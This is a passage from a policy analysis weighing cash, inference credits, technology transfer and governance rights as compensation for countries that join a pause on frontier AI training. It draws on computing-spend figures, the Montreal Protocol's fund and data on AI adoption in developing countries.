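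The deal would also have to specify who keeps the margin between the credits' list price and their cost. If the paying government bought the credits at list price, it would spend $3 billion on something worth $1.2 billion to the recipient, and much of the difference would go to the AI company. The argument for paying in services only works if companies supply them at close to cost.

### Using computers freed from training

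A pause could make inference much cheaper to provide, because developers would have computers they could no longer use for large training runs. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, so a complete halt to development would have freed about 60 percent of its computing. The split at OpenAI is similar. Epoch AI puts inference at about 40 percent of OpenAI's computing, compared with about 31 percent in 2024 ($1.8 billion, against $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research).

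A pause on only large training runs would free less computing. Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use much of their development computing for experiments, generating training data and models they never release. The draft treaty would allow some of this work to continue on a small scale, but its restrictions on research would stop part of it.

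Even so, the amounts are large. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If 60 percent of that still went to development, a complete halt would free computing worth about $30 billion a year at a single company. A halt would free a smaller share of the world's computing, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they all used 60 percent of their computing for development, a halt would have freed less than 30 percent of the world total.

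Developers have already promised to pay for many of these computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a company has to pay for a computer that it can't use for training, letting another country's health ministry use it adds little to the company's costs. A purchase guarantee for data centres could also pay the owners for this spare capacity.

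But the cost is low only if nobody else wants the computers. A company that lends them to the health ministry when it could rent them to a bank gives up the bank's money, and the test should count this as part of C. If so many computers become available that companies can't find customers for them, they will probably cut their prices. A country with cash could then buy inference cheaply too, and credits would lose most of their advantage. Credits keep their advantage where companies hold prices well above cost, which is most likely for the few best models.

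The spare capacity also wouldn't last, since the chips would need replacing within a few years. Free computing would be good compensation for the early years of a pause, but a treaty that promised the same amount for decades would require a supply of new chips.

### What donors get out of paying in services

Paying in services may win support that cash wouldn't. The US government already wants other countries to use American AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November regulation, says the country is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Paying in hosted access would serve that aim, and AI companies that gained customers might lobby for it.

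O'Keefe thinks that sharing AI's benefits could be an attractive alternative to Chinese development programmes. In the podcast, he repeats a saying that a visit from China brings a hospital while a visit from the United States brings a lecture. He also warns that funding has been a persistent problem for international arms control, so a form of payment that the payers like has advantages.

Greater political support could make services the better choice even when recipients value them at less than they cost to supply. Suppose a legislature would approve either $1 billion in cash or credits that cost $2 billion to supply, and recipients value the credits at 70 cents per dollar of cost. Recipients would get $1.4 billion of value from the credits, compared with $1 billion from the cash. Nobody knows whether legislatures would be this much more generous with credits.

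The donor's motives might also put recipients off. A ministry that builds its software around one American company's models may find it expensive to switch later, and some governments would rather use Chinese or freely downloadable models. Recipients with these concerns would value the credits less, just when the donor was most enthusiastic about them.

### Designing hosted access

Hosted access is easy to adjust. The provider can choose which model to offer, who may use it and for what, and can change most of these settings later. The main choices affect both risk and value:

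| Choice | Options | Effect on the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Model generation | The newest model, or one that is one to three generations old | An older model can do less and may have free substitutes |
| Scope | A general model, or a narrow one for a job such as medical diagnosis | A narrow model is easier to test for dangers but has fewer uses |
| Restrictions on answers | Few filters, or filters that block dangerous subjects | Filters also block some legitimate work |
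| Monitoring | Occasional audits, or live checks on requests | A government may not want to submit confidential data |
| Speed and volume | Full speed, or limits on speed and on how many copies run at once | Large automated projects take longer |
| Revocability | The provider can end access at once, or only after notice | Notice makes it safer to build public services around the model |
| Information about the model | Basic instructions, or details of how the developer built and trained it | More detail makes it easier to judge whether the model suits local needs |

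A provider of computing time has a similar range of options. It can let a recipient run existing models but not train new ones, or in future it might use features built into the chips to prevent training runs above a certain size.

Some of these restrictions burden the recipient much less than others. A limit on how many copies can run at once would hardly affect a clinic that sends a few requests an hour, but it could stop someone from using thousands of copies to automate AI research. Live monitoring would be harder for governments to accept. A tax authority might refuse to send its citizens' records to a foreign company, even if the model was very useful. Filters can also make a model less useful in ways that aren't obvious beforehand. In its June statement, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

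Most restrictions reduce V but do little to reduce C. A country might value full access at 80 cents per dollar of list price and a filtered, monitored version at 40 cents, but the provider would need nearly as many computers to supply the restricted version. So a payer that wants tight control should expect to offer more credits or add some cash. It should also estimate V for the restricted service it offers, not for full access.

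### What countries can already buy

A strong objection to paying in services is that most countries already have access to the existing models. Anyone in a supported country can pay for Fable 5.2, and a government that received cash could buy as much of it as it wanted. Free models also tend to catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that new frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Hosted access to a model two generations old might therefore be worth almost nothing.

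Free models catch up with the best privately hosted ones partly through large training runs, which the draft treaty would ban. The best privately hosted models might therefore stay scarce for longer during a pause than they do now, although better methods would probably still close some of the gap.

The objection is mostly right, though, for ordinary use of models that anyone can buy. The payer can add only a discount, priority when computers are busy, or a guarantee that the service will continue.

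A discount is useful for services the country wants, but it is no better than cash for purchases the country already planned. Its main advantage is that a company may be able to offer it cheaply to users who would never have paid full price.

Priority is worth most when capacity is short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, nearly twice as fast as its raw computing power. Computers freed from training would add to that capacity at first, so a promise of priority might be worth little in the early years of a pause. It could become valuable later if a cap on chip production held back supply while demand kept growing.

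A guarantee of continuity is harder to buy today. Companies regularly retire old models, and a hospital that has tested one model may not want to switch to another. Under a pause, a developer could promise to keep a particular model running for ten years at an agreed price. But Anthropic could not have kept such a promise in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to stop. A guarantee that covered this risk would have to bind the United States as well as the company.

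## The case for transferring technology and research capacity

A country that rents AI depends on the company that hosts it and on the government that can order that company to cut off access. Cash does little to reduce this dependence if the country spends it on renting more AI. Some people therefore argue that fair compensation should leave a country able to run, adapt and develop AI systems itself. They call this technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues define as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own people's values and needs, without undue foreign control.

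Dependence on foreign AI has two main dangers. The countries that control AI could demand political concessions for it, as oil producers sometimes do for oil. Other countries may also find it hard to regulate systems that foreigners build. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also objects on grounds of fairness. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that these countries could come to depend on foreign AI that companies trained on their own national data.

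A country that received cash couldn't necessarily buy the AI capacity it wanted, because much of the know-how isn't for sale. AI companies rarely publish everything needed to repeat a training run. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe an early example of this problem. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. People could hire a Chamberlen, but other doctors couldn't learn the technique. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard within a decade.

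### Who makes the argument

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, combines three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It treats money and technology as complements and makes safety a condition of sharing, so a donor could refuse to transfer something dangerous and still follow the framework.

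In July, the African digital-rights organisation CIPESA (2026) published a joint statement by two coalitions of civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The coalitions argue that poorer countries supply AI companies with cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water but have little control over the result. They want to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which all countries share a problem but some have a greater duty to solve it. In practice, this would mean international funding for locally led AI infrastructure and models. They also want a public computing facility that serves a network of research centres, which they compare to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

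The coalitions argue that rich countries already owe this technology as a remedy for past unfairness. They were not writing about compensation for a pause, but if they are right, rich countries can't also count the technology as compensation for joining a new agreement. A negotiator might have to offer something extra, or at least faster delivery.

The Chinese-led proposals put more weight on development and state control. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, recommends a "controllable and secure" system for sharing algorithms, computing power and data. It criticises existing aid as short-term and fragmented, and proposes special development funds and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building technical capacity. Such debt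 relief would be a cash payment earned by building capacity, so cash and in-kind compensation can be combined.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025) go further than any of these, arguing that mid-sized powers should build frontier models together and that doing so is essential to their sovereignty. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which published the main findings, puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. A pause would forbid this joint development. Technology transfer could help these countries run and adapt existing models, but it couldn't replace the frontier development that Robinson and colleagues consider essential.

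### What could continue during a pause

Technology transfer includes activities on both sides of the line that Scher and colleagues draw between dangerous AI advances and current, safe applications.

| Type of transfer | Could it continue under their draft treaty? |
|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Yes, but inspectors would have to monitor all but the smallest clusters |
| Chip packaging | Yes, within any cap on chip production |
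| Local-language models and data | Yes, if the training stays below the limits |
| Engineering skills | Yes, for running, adapting, securing and testing existing models |
| Training methods | Only in part: basic methods for adapting models could continue, but better methods for training them from scratch mostly could not |
| Research grants | Yes for uses of AI in fields such as farming and health, no for work on more capable general models |

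Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to the World Internet Conference, so data centres would fill an obvious gap. But electricity and internet connections may be better compensation than computers. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues, and power lines and cables would be useful even to people who never use an AI model. This infrastructure would also keep its value if the pause became stricter and inspectors had to switch off the chips.

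Dennis and colleagues consider chip packaging a more realistic business for a developing country to enter than chipmaking, which takes a great deal of capital and expertise. Packaging means enclosing finished chips and connecting them so that they can work in a computer. But if a treaty capped chip production, a new packaging plant would mostly take business from existing plants, whose owners might then ask for compensation too.

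Local-language models fit a pause much better. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives the example of N-ATLAS, a Nigerian multilingual model that anyone can download. Adapting a model takes far less computing than building one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per model weight for each token of text. Adapting a model with 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, or roughly 85,000 books, would therefore take:

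6 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The draft treaty lets anyone use more than twice that amount without permission. The donor wouldn't have to release a secret model either, since developers can already download capable ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the ability to study and adapt frontier AI among the main benefits of open weights for developing regions. Developers often lack good text and speech data in the local language, which a donor could pay local people to collect.

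Research on training methods is harder to include in a compensation package. Dennis and colleagues suggest funding methods that need less data, because these would make AI development cheaper for newcomers and leading companies want them too. Under a pause, those same benefits would be a reason to refuse the grant, since better methods weaken a limit on computing. Research that only makes finished models cheaper to run would be safer to fund, and it would let the same spending on hosted access and local data centres support more use.

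The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together, as they have for some medicines. A pool would help with patented software and chip designs, but probably less with training methods, which companies tend to keep secret. Licences can also carry conditions that defeat their purpose. Dennis and colleagues note that many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had clauses that kept recipients from adapting what they received.

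### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing makes the recipient better off without much changing the balance of power between it and the giver, while power sharing does change that balance. Monitored access to a model is benefit sharing. Power sharing includes handing over an unmonitored copy of the best model's weights, or granting a veto over how the owner uses that model. The two categories overlap, because even money can shift power if the sum is large enough and the giver can't take it back.

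A Nigerian language model would make Nigeria less dependent without threatening the United States. Tens of thousands of chips and a team that knew how to train frontier models might make a country a serious rival if the pause ended. Most technology transfer falls somewhere between these two cases.

A state with little AI industry has little to give up, so it may be satisfied with benefits. But a state that closes a serious AI programme gives up the ability to catch up and much of its bargaining power, in return for benefits that the leading country could later withdraw. If the leader secretly continued and built far more powerful AI, it might no longer need to keep its promises. China and the United States would each have good reason to fear this in a deal with the other, and India might too, on a smaller scale.

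Such a state could reasonably ask for power over the agreement itself, such as its own inspectors at the leader's data centres or a vote on when to raise the training limit. A seat on the draft treaty's governing council, beside the United States and China, would be especially valuable. Seats and inspection rights cost little, and granting them doesn't give anyone chips or training methods. But each new vote would make decisions harder, and the two leaders may refuse to let others outvote them on what they regard as national security.

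The state might also insist on keeping its research team together so that it could restart quickly if the other side cheated. Paying that team to work on safety testing or medical AI would be a form of technology funding that preserved some of the state's power, along with some of the risk. Offering more to countries with serious AI programmes also gives others a reason to start one before they sign.

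Benefits alone might not satisfy people who want self-determination. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that if the United States uses benefit sharing to reinforce its own dominance, poorer countries may gain little autonomy or influence. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, but treat the right to a say in governing it as a separate claim. A country could accept their argument and still think that a generous package of services fails to meet the more important claim, which is to a say in governance.

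### How the ozone treaty paid for technology

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-developed precedent for compensating countries with technology. Its Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990, helps developing countries meet their obligations. TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, reports in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) that the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, an average of about $420,000 per project.

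The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. It also includes higher running costs for a limited period. The fund's Executive Committee must choose the most cost-effective option, avoid paying for anything twice and take savings into account. In simplified form:

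Grant = equipment + licences + retraining and research + temporary running costs − savings

In an invented example, a refrigerator factory needs $800,000 of equipment, $100,000 of licences and $100,000 of retraining and research. Its materials cost an extra $200,000 during the transition, but the new process saves $150,000. The grant would cover the net cost of $1.05 million. The owner ends up with a factory that makes refrigerators without the banned chemical, but is not entitled to additional cash for giving the chemical up.

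Real projects follow this pattern. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, describes how Walton, a manufacturer in Bangladesh, switched from the refrigerant HFC-134a to isobutane. In July 2026 the fund approved $14 million for 43 projects in 22 countries through UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency (Refindustry, *UNIDO secures $14 million for 43 cooling and climate projects*, 2026).

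MOPAN, a network of 19 governments that assesses the organisations they fund, found that the Multilateral Fund had been "extremely successful" in helping developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol. *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (MOPAN, 2020) reports that the fund had met, or was on track to meet, the vast majority of its targets. MOPAN also praised the fund for having independent experts verify each country's progress for every instalment of a national plan. However, the assessment can't show how much of the success came from the money, because it had no comparison group and countries had other reasons to comply, including the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members.

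The evidence on skills is weaker. MOPAN found that the fund monitored training and institution-building less well than investment in equipment, and that its proposals didn't explicitly analyse whether local partners had the capacity to sustain the results. Advocates of self-determination care most about training, institutions and local capacity. MOPAN also noted large unexplained emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, which raised doubts about whether the gains would last. Scientists could detect CFC-11 in the air, but they couldn't detect a secret training run that way.

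The fund also shows that a substitute thought to be safe can turn out to be harmful. Many factories switched to HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments later agreed to reduce those too. Rules listed by UNEP let companies that had already converted receive money to convert a second time. An AI fund might likewise pay a laboratory to move into research that seemed harmless, then have to pay it again to leave that research.

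### Where the comparison fails

A refrigerator factory could switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, but AI developers have no known substitute that would let them keep building more capable frontier models without the risks the pause is meant to prevent.

The closest equivalent to a conversion is moving a data centre from training to inference. A fund could pay for new networking equipment and software, retrain the staff and cover part of the lost income for a few years. That would help some compute investors, but most developing countries have no frontier training to convert. They would lose the better AI they would have used later, and they would get almost nothing for that under the ozone fund's formula.

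When factories close early or stand idle without a replacement, the fund's list covers the cost of the lost capacity, which is close to ordinary cash compensation. So where no substitute exists, the precedent supports cash at least as much as technology. The fund's rules for checking costs and paying in instalments would still be useful for the parts of a deal that build something.

Compensation for an AI pause would also involve much larger sums than the ozone fund has approved. The fund's total since 1991 is less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone committed to spend on computing in 2026.

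### Whether the transfers would work

Technology transfer is slow. Governments set up the ozone fund in 1990, and developing countries are still phasing out one group of ozone-damaging chemicals, with a deadline of 2030. MOPAN found delays in carrying out projects. An AI programme would need time to bring power to a site, build a data centre and train people to run it, and a doctorate might take four or five years. In a five-year pause, much of the benefit would arrive after the country had done what it agreed to do. Cash or hosted access could fill the gap, but a country that wanted independence would remain dependent in the meantime. This objection is much weaker for a pause lasting decades.

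Skilled people may also leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. They recommend creating good jobs at home as well as training more people, so a donor should fund salaries and laboratories for years after the courses end. A pause might help a little, because leading companies that couldn't run large training projects might hire fewer foreign researchers. But they might hire the same people to work on products instead.

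The most serious practical problem with in-kind transfers is that AI projects need several inputs at once. Suppose a national project has enough chips for 100 units of work, enough electricity for 60 and enough engineers for 30. It can do only 30 units, and more chips would add nothing. Doubling the number of engineers would double its output, but then electricity would become the limit. A donor that chooses the package from abroad, or wants to support its own chip companies, can easily supply the wrong input. The recipient would do better with a budget it can move between chips, power, people and data. Such a budget is close to cash, though the recipient would still need help obtaining anything that other countries restrict.

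The last objection is that people could use the same skills for forbidden training. An engineer who can adapt a large model knows part of how to build one. Civil nuclear assistance has raised a similar worry about weapons programmes. But skills are only one input, and engineers without a large supply of chips couldn't complete a forbidden run quickly. If inspectors kept track of the chips, donors could therefore teach people fairly freely how to run, adapt and test models. They would have to be more careful about sharing methods that let a training run use fewer chips.

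## What developing countries would value

Developing countries have said a good deal about what they want from AI, but never in response to an offer of compensation for a pause, because nobody has made one. Their requests also don't include prices. A better guide to what they would accept is how people and firms in these countries already use cheap or free AI, and what stops them from using more.

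### What governments have asked for

At the United Nations in September 2026, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America mainly asked for influence. None of the speakers in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, asked for money. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and objected to standards that they had little part in writing. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

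Two months earlier, China had used a conference in Shanghai to offer developing countries training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as saying that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He wanted countries to be able to take up the technology first. The draft treaty would leave Mongolia free to adapt existing models and train small ones, though a pause might sound like the early regulation he warned against.

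At a forum in Cairo that autumn, the former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf warned that AI could deepen dependence on foreign software, data and computing power. He called for joint training and AI in local languages, according to Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026). The article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which had an interest in quoting people who favor Chinese technology.

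India may care less about a limit on frontier training than about the benefits that come with it. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that analysts see wider adoption as a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown, because India isn't yet pushing the frontier. This view is not an official position.

All of this is weak evidence of what a state would trade for. A foreign minister gives up nothing by asking for a greater say, and the request unites countries that would disagree about how to divide a fund. The Security Council was also discussing who should govern AI, so speakers naturally talked about governance. A government might well choose cash in private but avoid asking for it publicly, because a minister who asked for cash in return for supporting safety rules might seem to be selling the country's vote.

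### What limits the use of AI

About 2 billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population, were still offline in 2026, according to the UN agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). A Xinhua article on the same ITU survey, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), gives separate figures for rich and poor countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), on AI in low- and middle-income countries, adds data on electricity, prices and use.

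| Measure | Low-income countries | High-income countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | Less than half | Nearly everyone | World Bank |
| People who use the internet, 2026 | 32% | 93% | 王 |
| People aged 10 or over who own a mobile phone, 2026 | 57% | Over 95% | 王 |
| People living in an area with 5G coverage, 2026 | 4% | 86% | 王 |
| Price of a typical smartphone as a share of monthly income, 2024 | About 60% | About 4% | World Bank |
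| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 | 0.7% | Nearly 25% | World Bank |

In low-income countries, a basic fixed broadband plan also costs 29 percent of the average monthly income. Someone who bought a typical smartphone and paid for the plan for a year would spend about four months' average income (0.6 + 12 × 0.29 = 4.1) before paying anything for AI. Families can share a connection and mobile data may cost less, but a free AI subscription wouldn't cover the main expense.

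The AI itself has become much cheaper. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of processing a million tokens with a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from around $20 to $0.07. The newest models cost far more, but many useful tasks don't need them.

The World Bank asked businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand that didn't use AI for their main reason, and the most common answers were lack of knowledge and high cost. AI credits would help with cost, but a small manufacturer would still need to learn what to do with a model. Power is also a problem. About three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report electrical outages.

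In countries short of foreign currency, a firm that knows which AI services it wants may be unable to pay for them, because it can't get dollars or use a credit card with a foreign provider. Inference credits would solve this problem, so they could be worth more to such a firm than the same sum in local currency. Compensation paid in dollars would also solve it if the central bank let firms have some of the dollars.

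Many people also lack the skills to use AI well. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. A voice service can help people who don't read, but they still have to judge whether its advice is good. Language also accounts for part of the gap in AI use, even after allowing for income, electricity and internet access.

Models that work well in rich countries can also fail elsewhere. The World Bank describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries. Another tool, which screens for eye damage caused by diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics didn't match its training images. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study by Kapur and Rosenberg for the US think tank New America, concludes from interviews,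 surveys and case studies that a model's fit with local conditions matters more than its benchmark scores.

In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. They could keep wiring schools and adapting small models throughout a pause. If he is right, low-income countries would lose less in the first few years of a pause than one might expect.

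Developing countries would still lose something from a pause. Better models might overcome some of these obstacles, for example by understanding more languages over a bad phone line. Progress at the frontier also tends to make older capabilities cheaper. These losses would grow with the length of the pause, and countries that had by then built the networks and trained the people would lose the most.

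### What people do with AI when they can get it

ChatGPT has a free version, so its use is a rough test of how much people want AI when it is free. By April 2025, 4.7 percent of internet users in lower-middle-income countries and 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries had adopted it. In low-income countries, only about a quarter of people were online, so the 0.7 percent of internet users in the table comes to about two people in every thousand. Since almost no internet users there had taken up a free chatbot, offering them free credits for a better one would probably change little on its own.

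Those figures are old for a technology that changes so quickly, and they leave out other chatbots. Microsoft found a smaller gap in late 2025, when 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. According to the World Bank, developing countries accounted for most of the 2025 users of four major chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread the technology anyway. This seems plausible in middle-income countries but much less likely in the poorest ones.

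Access can still be very valuable when someone organises its use. In a 2026 trial by Google DeepMind in Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That was more than a typical year's progress, and would move a median student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. Because teachers led the work, the result doesn't show what students would have gained from a free account alone.

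A separate project in Sierra Leone shows how much the method of delivery matters. According to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*, 95 percent of teachers there used WhatsApp daily, but only 3 percent searched the web for classroom materials, partly because data was expensive. Researchers therefore put an AI chatbot on WhatsApp, where teachers could ask it for lesson plans. An allowance for a browser-only service would have been nearly useless to most of these teachers.

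In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an assistant based on GPT-4. It helped businesses that were already doing well perform better but made weaker ones perform worse. Together with the result for stronger students in Sierra Leone, this suggests that free AI by itself may favour people who are already ahead. A government that cares about its poorest citizens should therefore value free AI less, or ask for training to go with it.

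The programmes that work can also be cheap. Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gave students in Ghana nearly a year of extra learning for about $5 each. At that price, a country could reach a million students for $5 million, and only part of that would pay for AI. A ministry given $100 million in credits could run a good national tutoring scheme and have most of them left over.

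Some of the best results don't need a frontier model. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecast led farmers to change their plans, and some saved as much as $560. Nuru, an app that identifies diseased crops from photographs, can run offline on a phone and diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. A pause would not stop projects like these, and there are more useful ways to support them than credits for a frontier model.

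The World Bank gives one figure for the money value of access, an estimate that schemes for buying a phone in instalments are worth as much to the average user in developing countries as a 3.4 to 6 percent rise in annual income. That is a large benefit from what amounts to a small loan. The trials of AI services usefully measured test scores or business results, but not what anyone would have paid for the services. A ministry could be very pleased with an AI tutor and still prefer the money for more teachers.

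### How free models reduce the value of an offer

Several of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Kimi. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption reaches record levels in 2025* credits DeepSeek with widening access in Africa and other places that American companies serve less well.

A country with this option would pay only for what hosted access adds:

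Most it would pay = value of the closed model − (value of the free model − cost of running the free model)

Suppose a closed model would be worth $50 million a year to a government, while a free model would be worth $40 million but cost $10 million to run. The free model would leave a net gain of $30 million, so the government should pay at most $20 million a year for access to the closed model. Without the free model, it would pay up to $50 million. A donor offering access to the closed model would overstate the value of its offer by $30 million if it ignored the free model.

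Access to free models is also more secure. After the US government suspended Anthropic's best models in June 2026, some governments may prefer a weaker model they hold themselves to a better one that another country can switch off. They would still need chips to run it, and few countries make those.

The supply of free models may not last. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that developers released openly fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Meta, which had released several strong open models, made a recent model, Muse Spark, a closed product. Models that are already public will stay available but fall behind newer ones. This is most serious in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers keep getting better tools.

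A pause would slow free models in catching up with closed ones, so the value of guaranteed access to closed models would depend largely on the size of the gap when the agreement was signed. If the best free model was only a few months behind, access would be worth little for most purposes. If developers had stopped releasing good models openly, it could be worth a great deal for as long as the pause lasted. Access would probably be valuable for cybersecurity either way, since a bank or power company would want the strongest defence available even if the difference was small.

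### Which form different countries would probably prefer

The government of a low-income country with a poor power supply would probably value cash or debt relief most. Few people there could use a large allowance of credits, and the government may have no plan for one. By mid-2026, Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy.

A donated data centre could even be a burden, because it needs electricity, repairs and staff every year, and the recipient might have to cut other spending to pay for them. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026), Grigorian argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that they often measure the full cost of these policies badly. Grigorian thinks they could adopt existing AI if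 they improved governance and business conditions. A donor can't supply either of those directly, though money and advice might help.

If the donor insisted on paying in kind, power lines, mobile networks and cheaper phones would probably be better choices than AI services. A small allowance for a few tested programmes, such as a tutor that works by text message, would also make sense. The recipient government might sincerely want some influence over the agreement too, even if half its population has no electricity, and granting this needn't reduce the cash.

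The Democratic Republic of Congo would have an additional claim to compensation. It mines about half the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors inside advanced chips. A cap on chip production could reduce its exports, and AI services would do little for the miners.

A large middle-income country with a software industry would value AI services much more. India is the clearest case. Its developers are more active on AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, than those of any rich country except the United States. Software companies can use enormous numbers of tokens, and many already pay for AI, so credits would replace some of their current spending and pay for some new work. A guarantee of continued access could be worth even more, because an Indian company that writes software for foreign clients could lose contracts if its tools stopped working for three weeks.

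India's losses from a pause are harder to judge. The World Bank warns that AI automation is putting growing pressure on countries that depend on call centres and back-office work. Slower progress might protect those jobs for a while, though software companies would miss out on better tools. A negotiator for the payers would certainly mention the possible benefit to jobs, and might argue that India should receive less.

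Who receives the credits within the country also matters. If they go to software companies, the government gets little to spend, and people who lose from the pause in other ways get nothing. A government seems more likely to agree to a mix of credits for industry and cash for the treasury than to either alone.

A state with its own AI programme would probably value hosted access least, since it would be accepting a rival's product instead of one it had hoped to build. Cash wouldn't restore its chance to catch up. It would be more interested in computing capacity, research funding and a say in when the limit rises, for the reasons advocates of self-determination give.

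Many countries don't fit neatly into one of these groups. India also has its own AI programme, which Lokmat Times' *Global South stakeholders identify key frictions and solutions for AI scaling* describes as giving start-ups access to chips. The same article praises a set of open Indian models for 22 of the country's languages, and the company Sarvam AI has trained models from scratch. India's software exporters might want guaranteed access to American models, its laboratories might want chips, and its finance ministry might prefer cash to both. Even a well-informed outsider would struggle to predict what such a government would choose.

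### How to find out

A compensation fund could let each country swap as much of its cash payment as it likes for inference credits, at any of several exchange rates. At a rate of $2.50, each dollar of cash buys credits with a list price of $2.50. The swap is then worthwhile only for credits that the country values at 40 cents or more per dollar of list price (1 ÷ 2.50 = 0.40).

Two countries might choose as follows. The numbers are invented.

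| Credits offered per dollar of cash | Lowest value at which a swap makes sense, per dollar of list price | Credits taken by a low-income country | Credits taken by a large middle-income country |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $10 million |
| $1.50 | $0.67 | $0 | $30 million |
| $2.50 | $0.40 | $1 million | $60 million |
| $5.00 | $0.20 | $4 million | $100 million |

The middle-income country takes $10 million of credits at full price, presumably because it was going to buy them anyway. It takes another $20 million at 67 cents per dollar of credits, so it values those at between 67 cents and $1 per dollar. It values the next $30 million at between 40 and 67 cents, and the last $40 million at between 20 and 40 cents. In total, credits with a list price of $100 million are worth between $43 million and $66 million to this country.

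For the low-income country, the first $4 million of credits is worth between $1 million and about $1.9 million. It didn't want the other $96 million even at 20 cents on the dollar, so those credits are worth at most $19.2 million to it. The whole package is worth less than about $21 million, and possibly close to $1 million. A payer that gave both countries the same credits would be treating them very unequally.

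If credits cost 60 cents per dollar of list price to supply, paying in credits saves the payer money only at rates below about $1.67 of credits (1 ÷ 0.60) for each dollar of cash they replace. At a rate of $1.50, the middle-income country would give up $20 million of cash for $30 million of credits. Those credits cost $18 million to supply, so the payer saves $2 million, and the country gets credits that it values at $23 million or more. At $2.50, the same country would give up $24 million of cash for credits that cost $36 million to supply, so the payer would do better to send cash.

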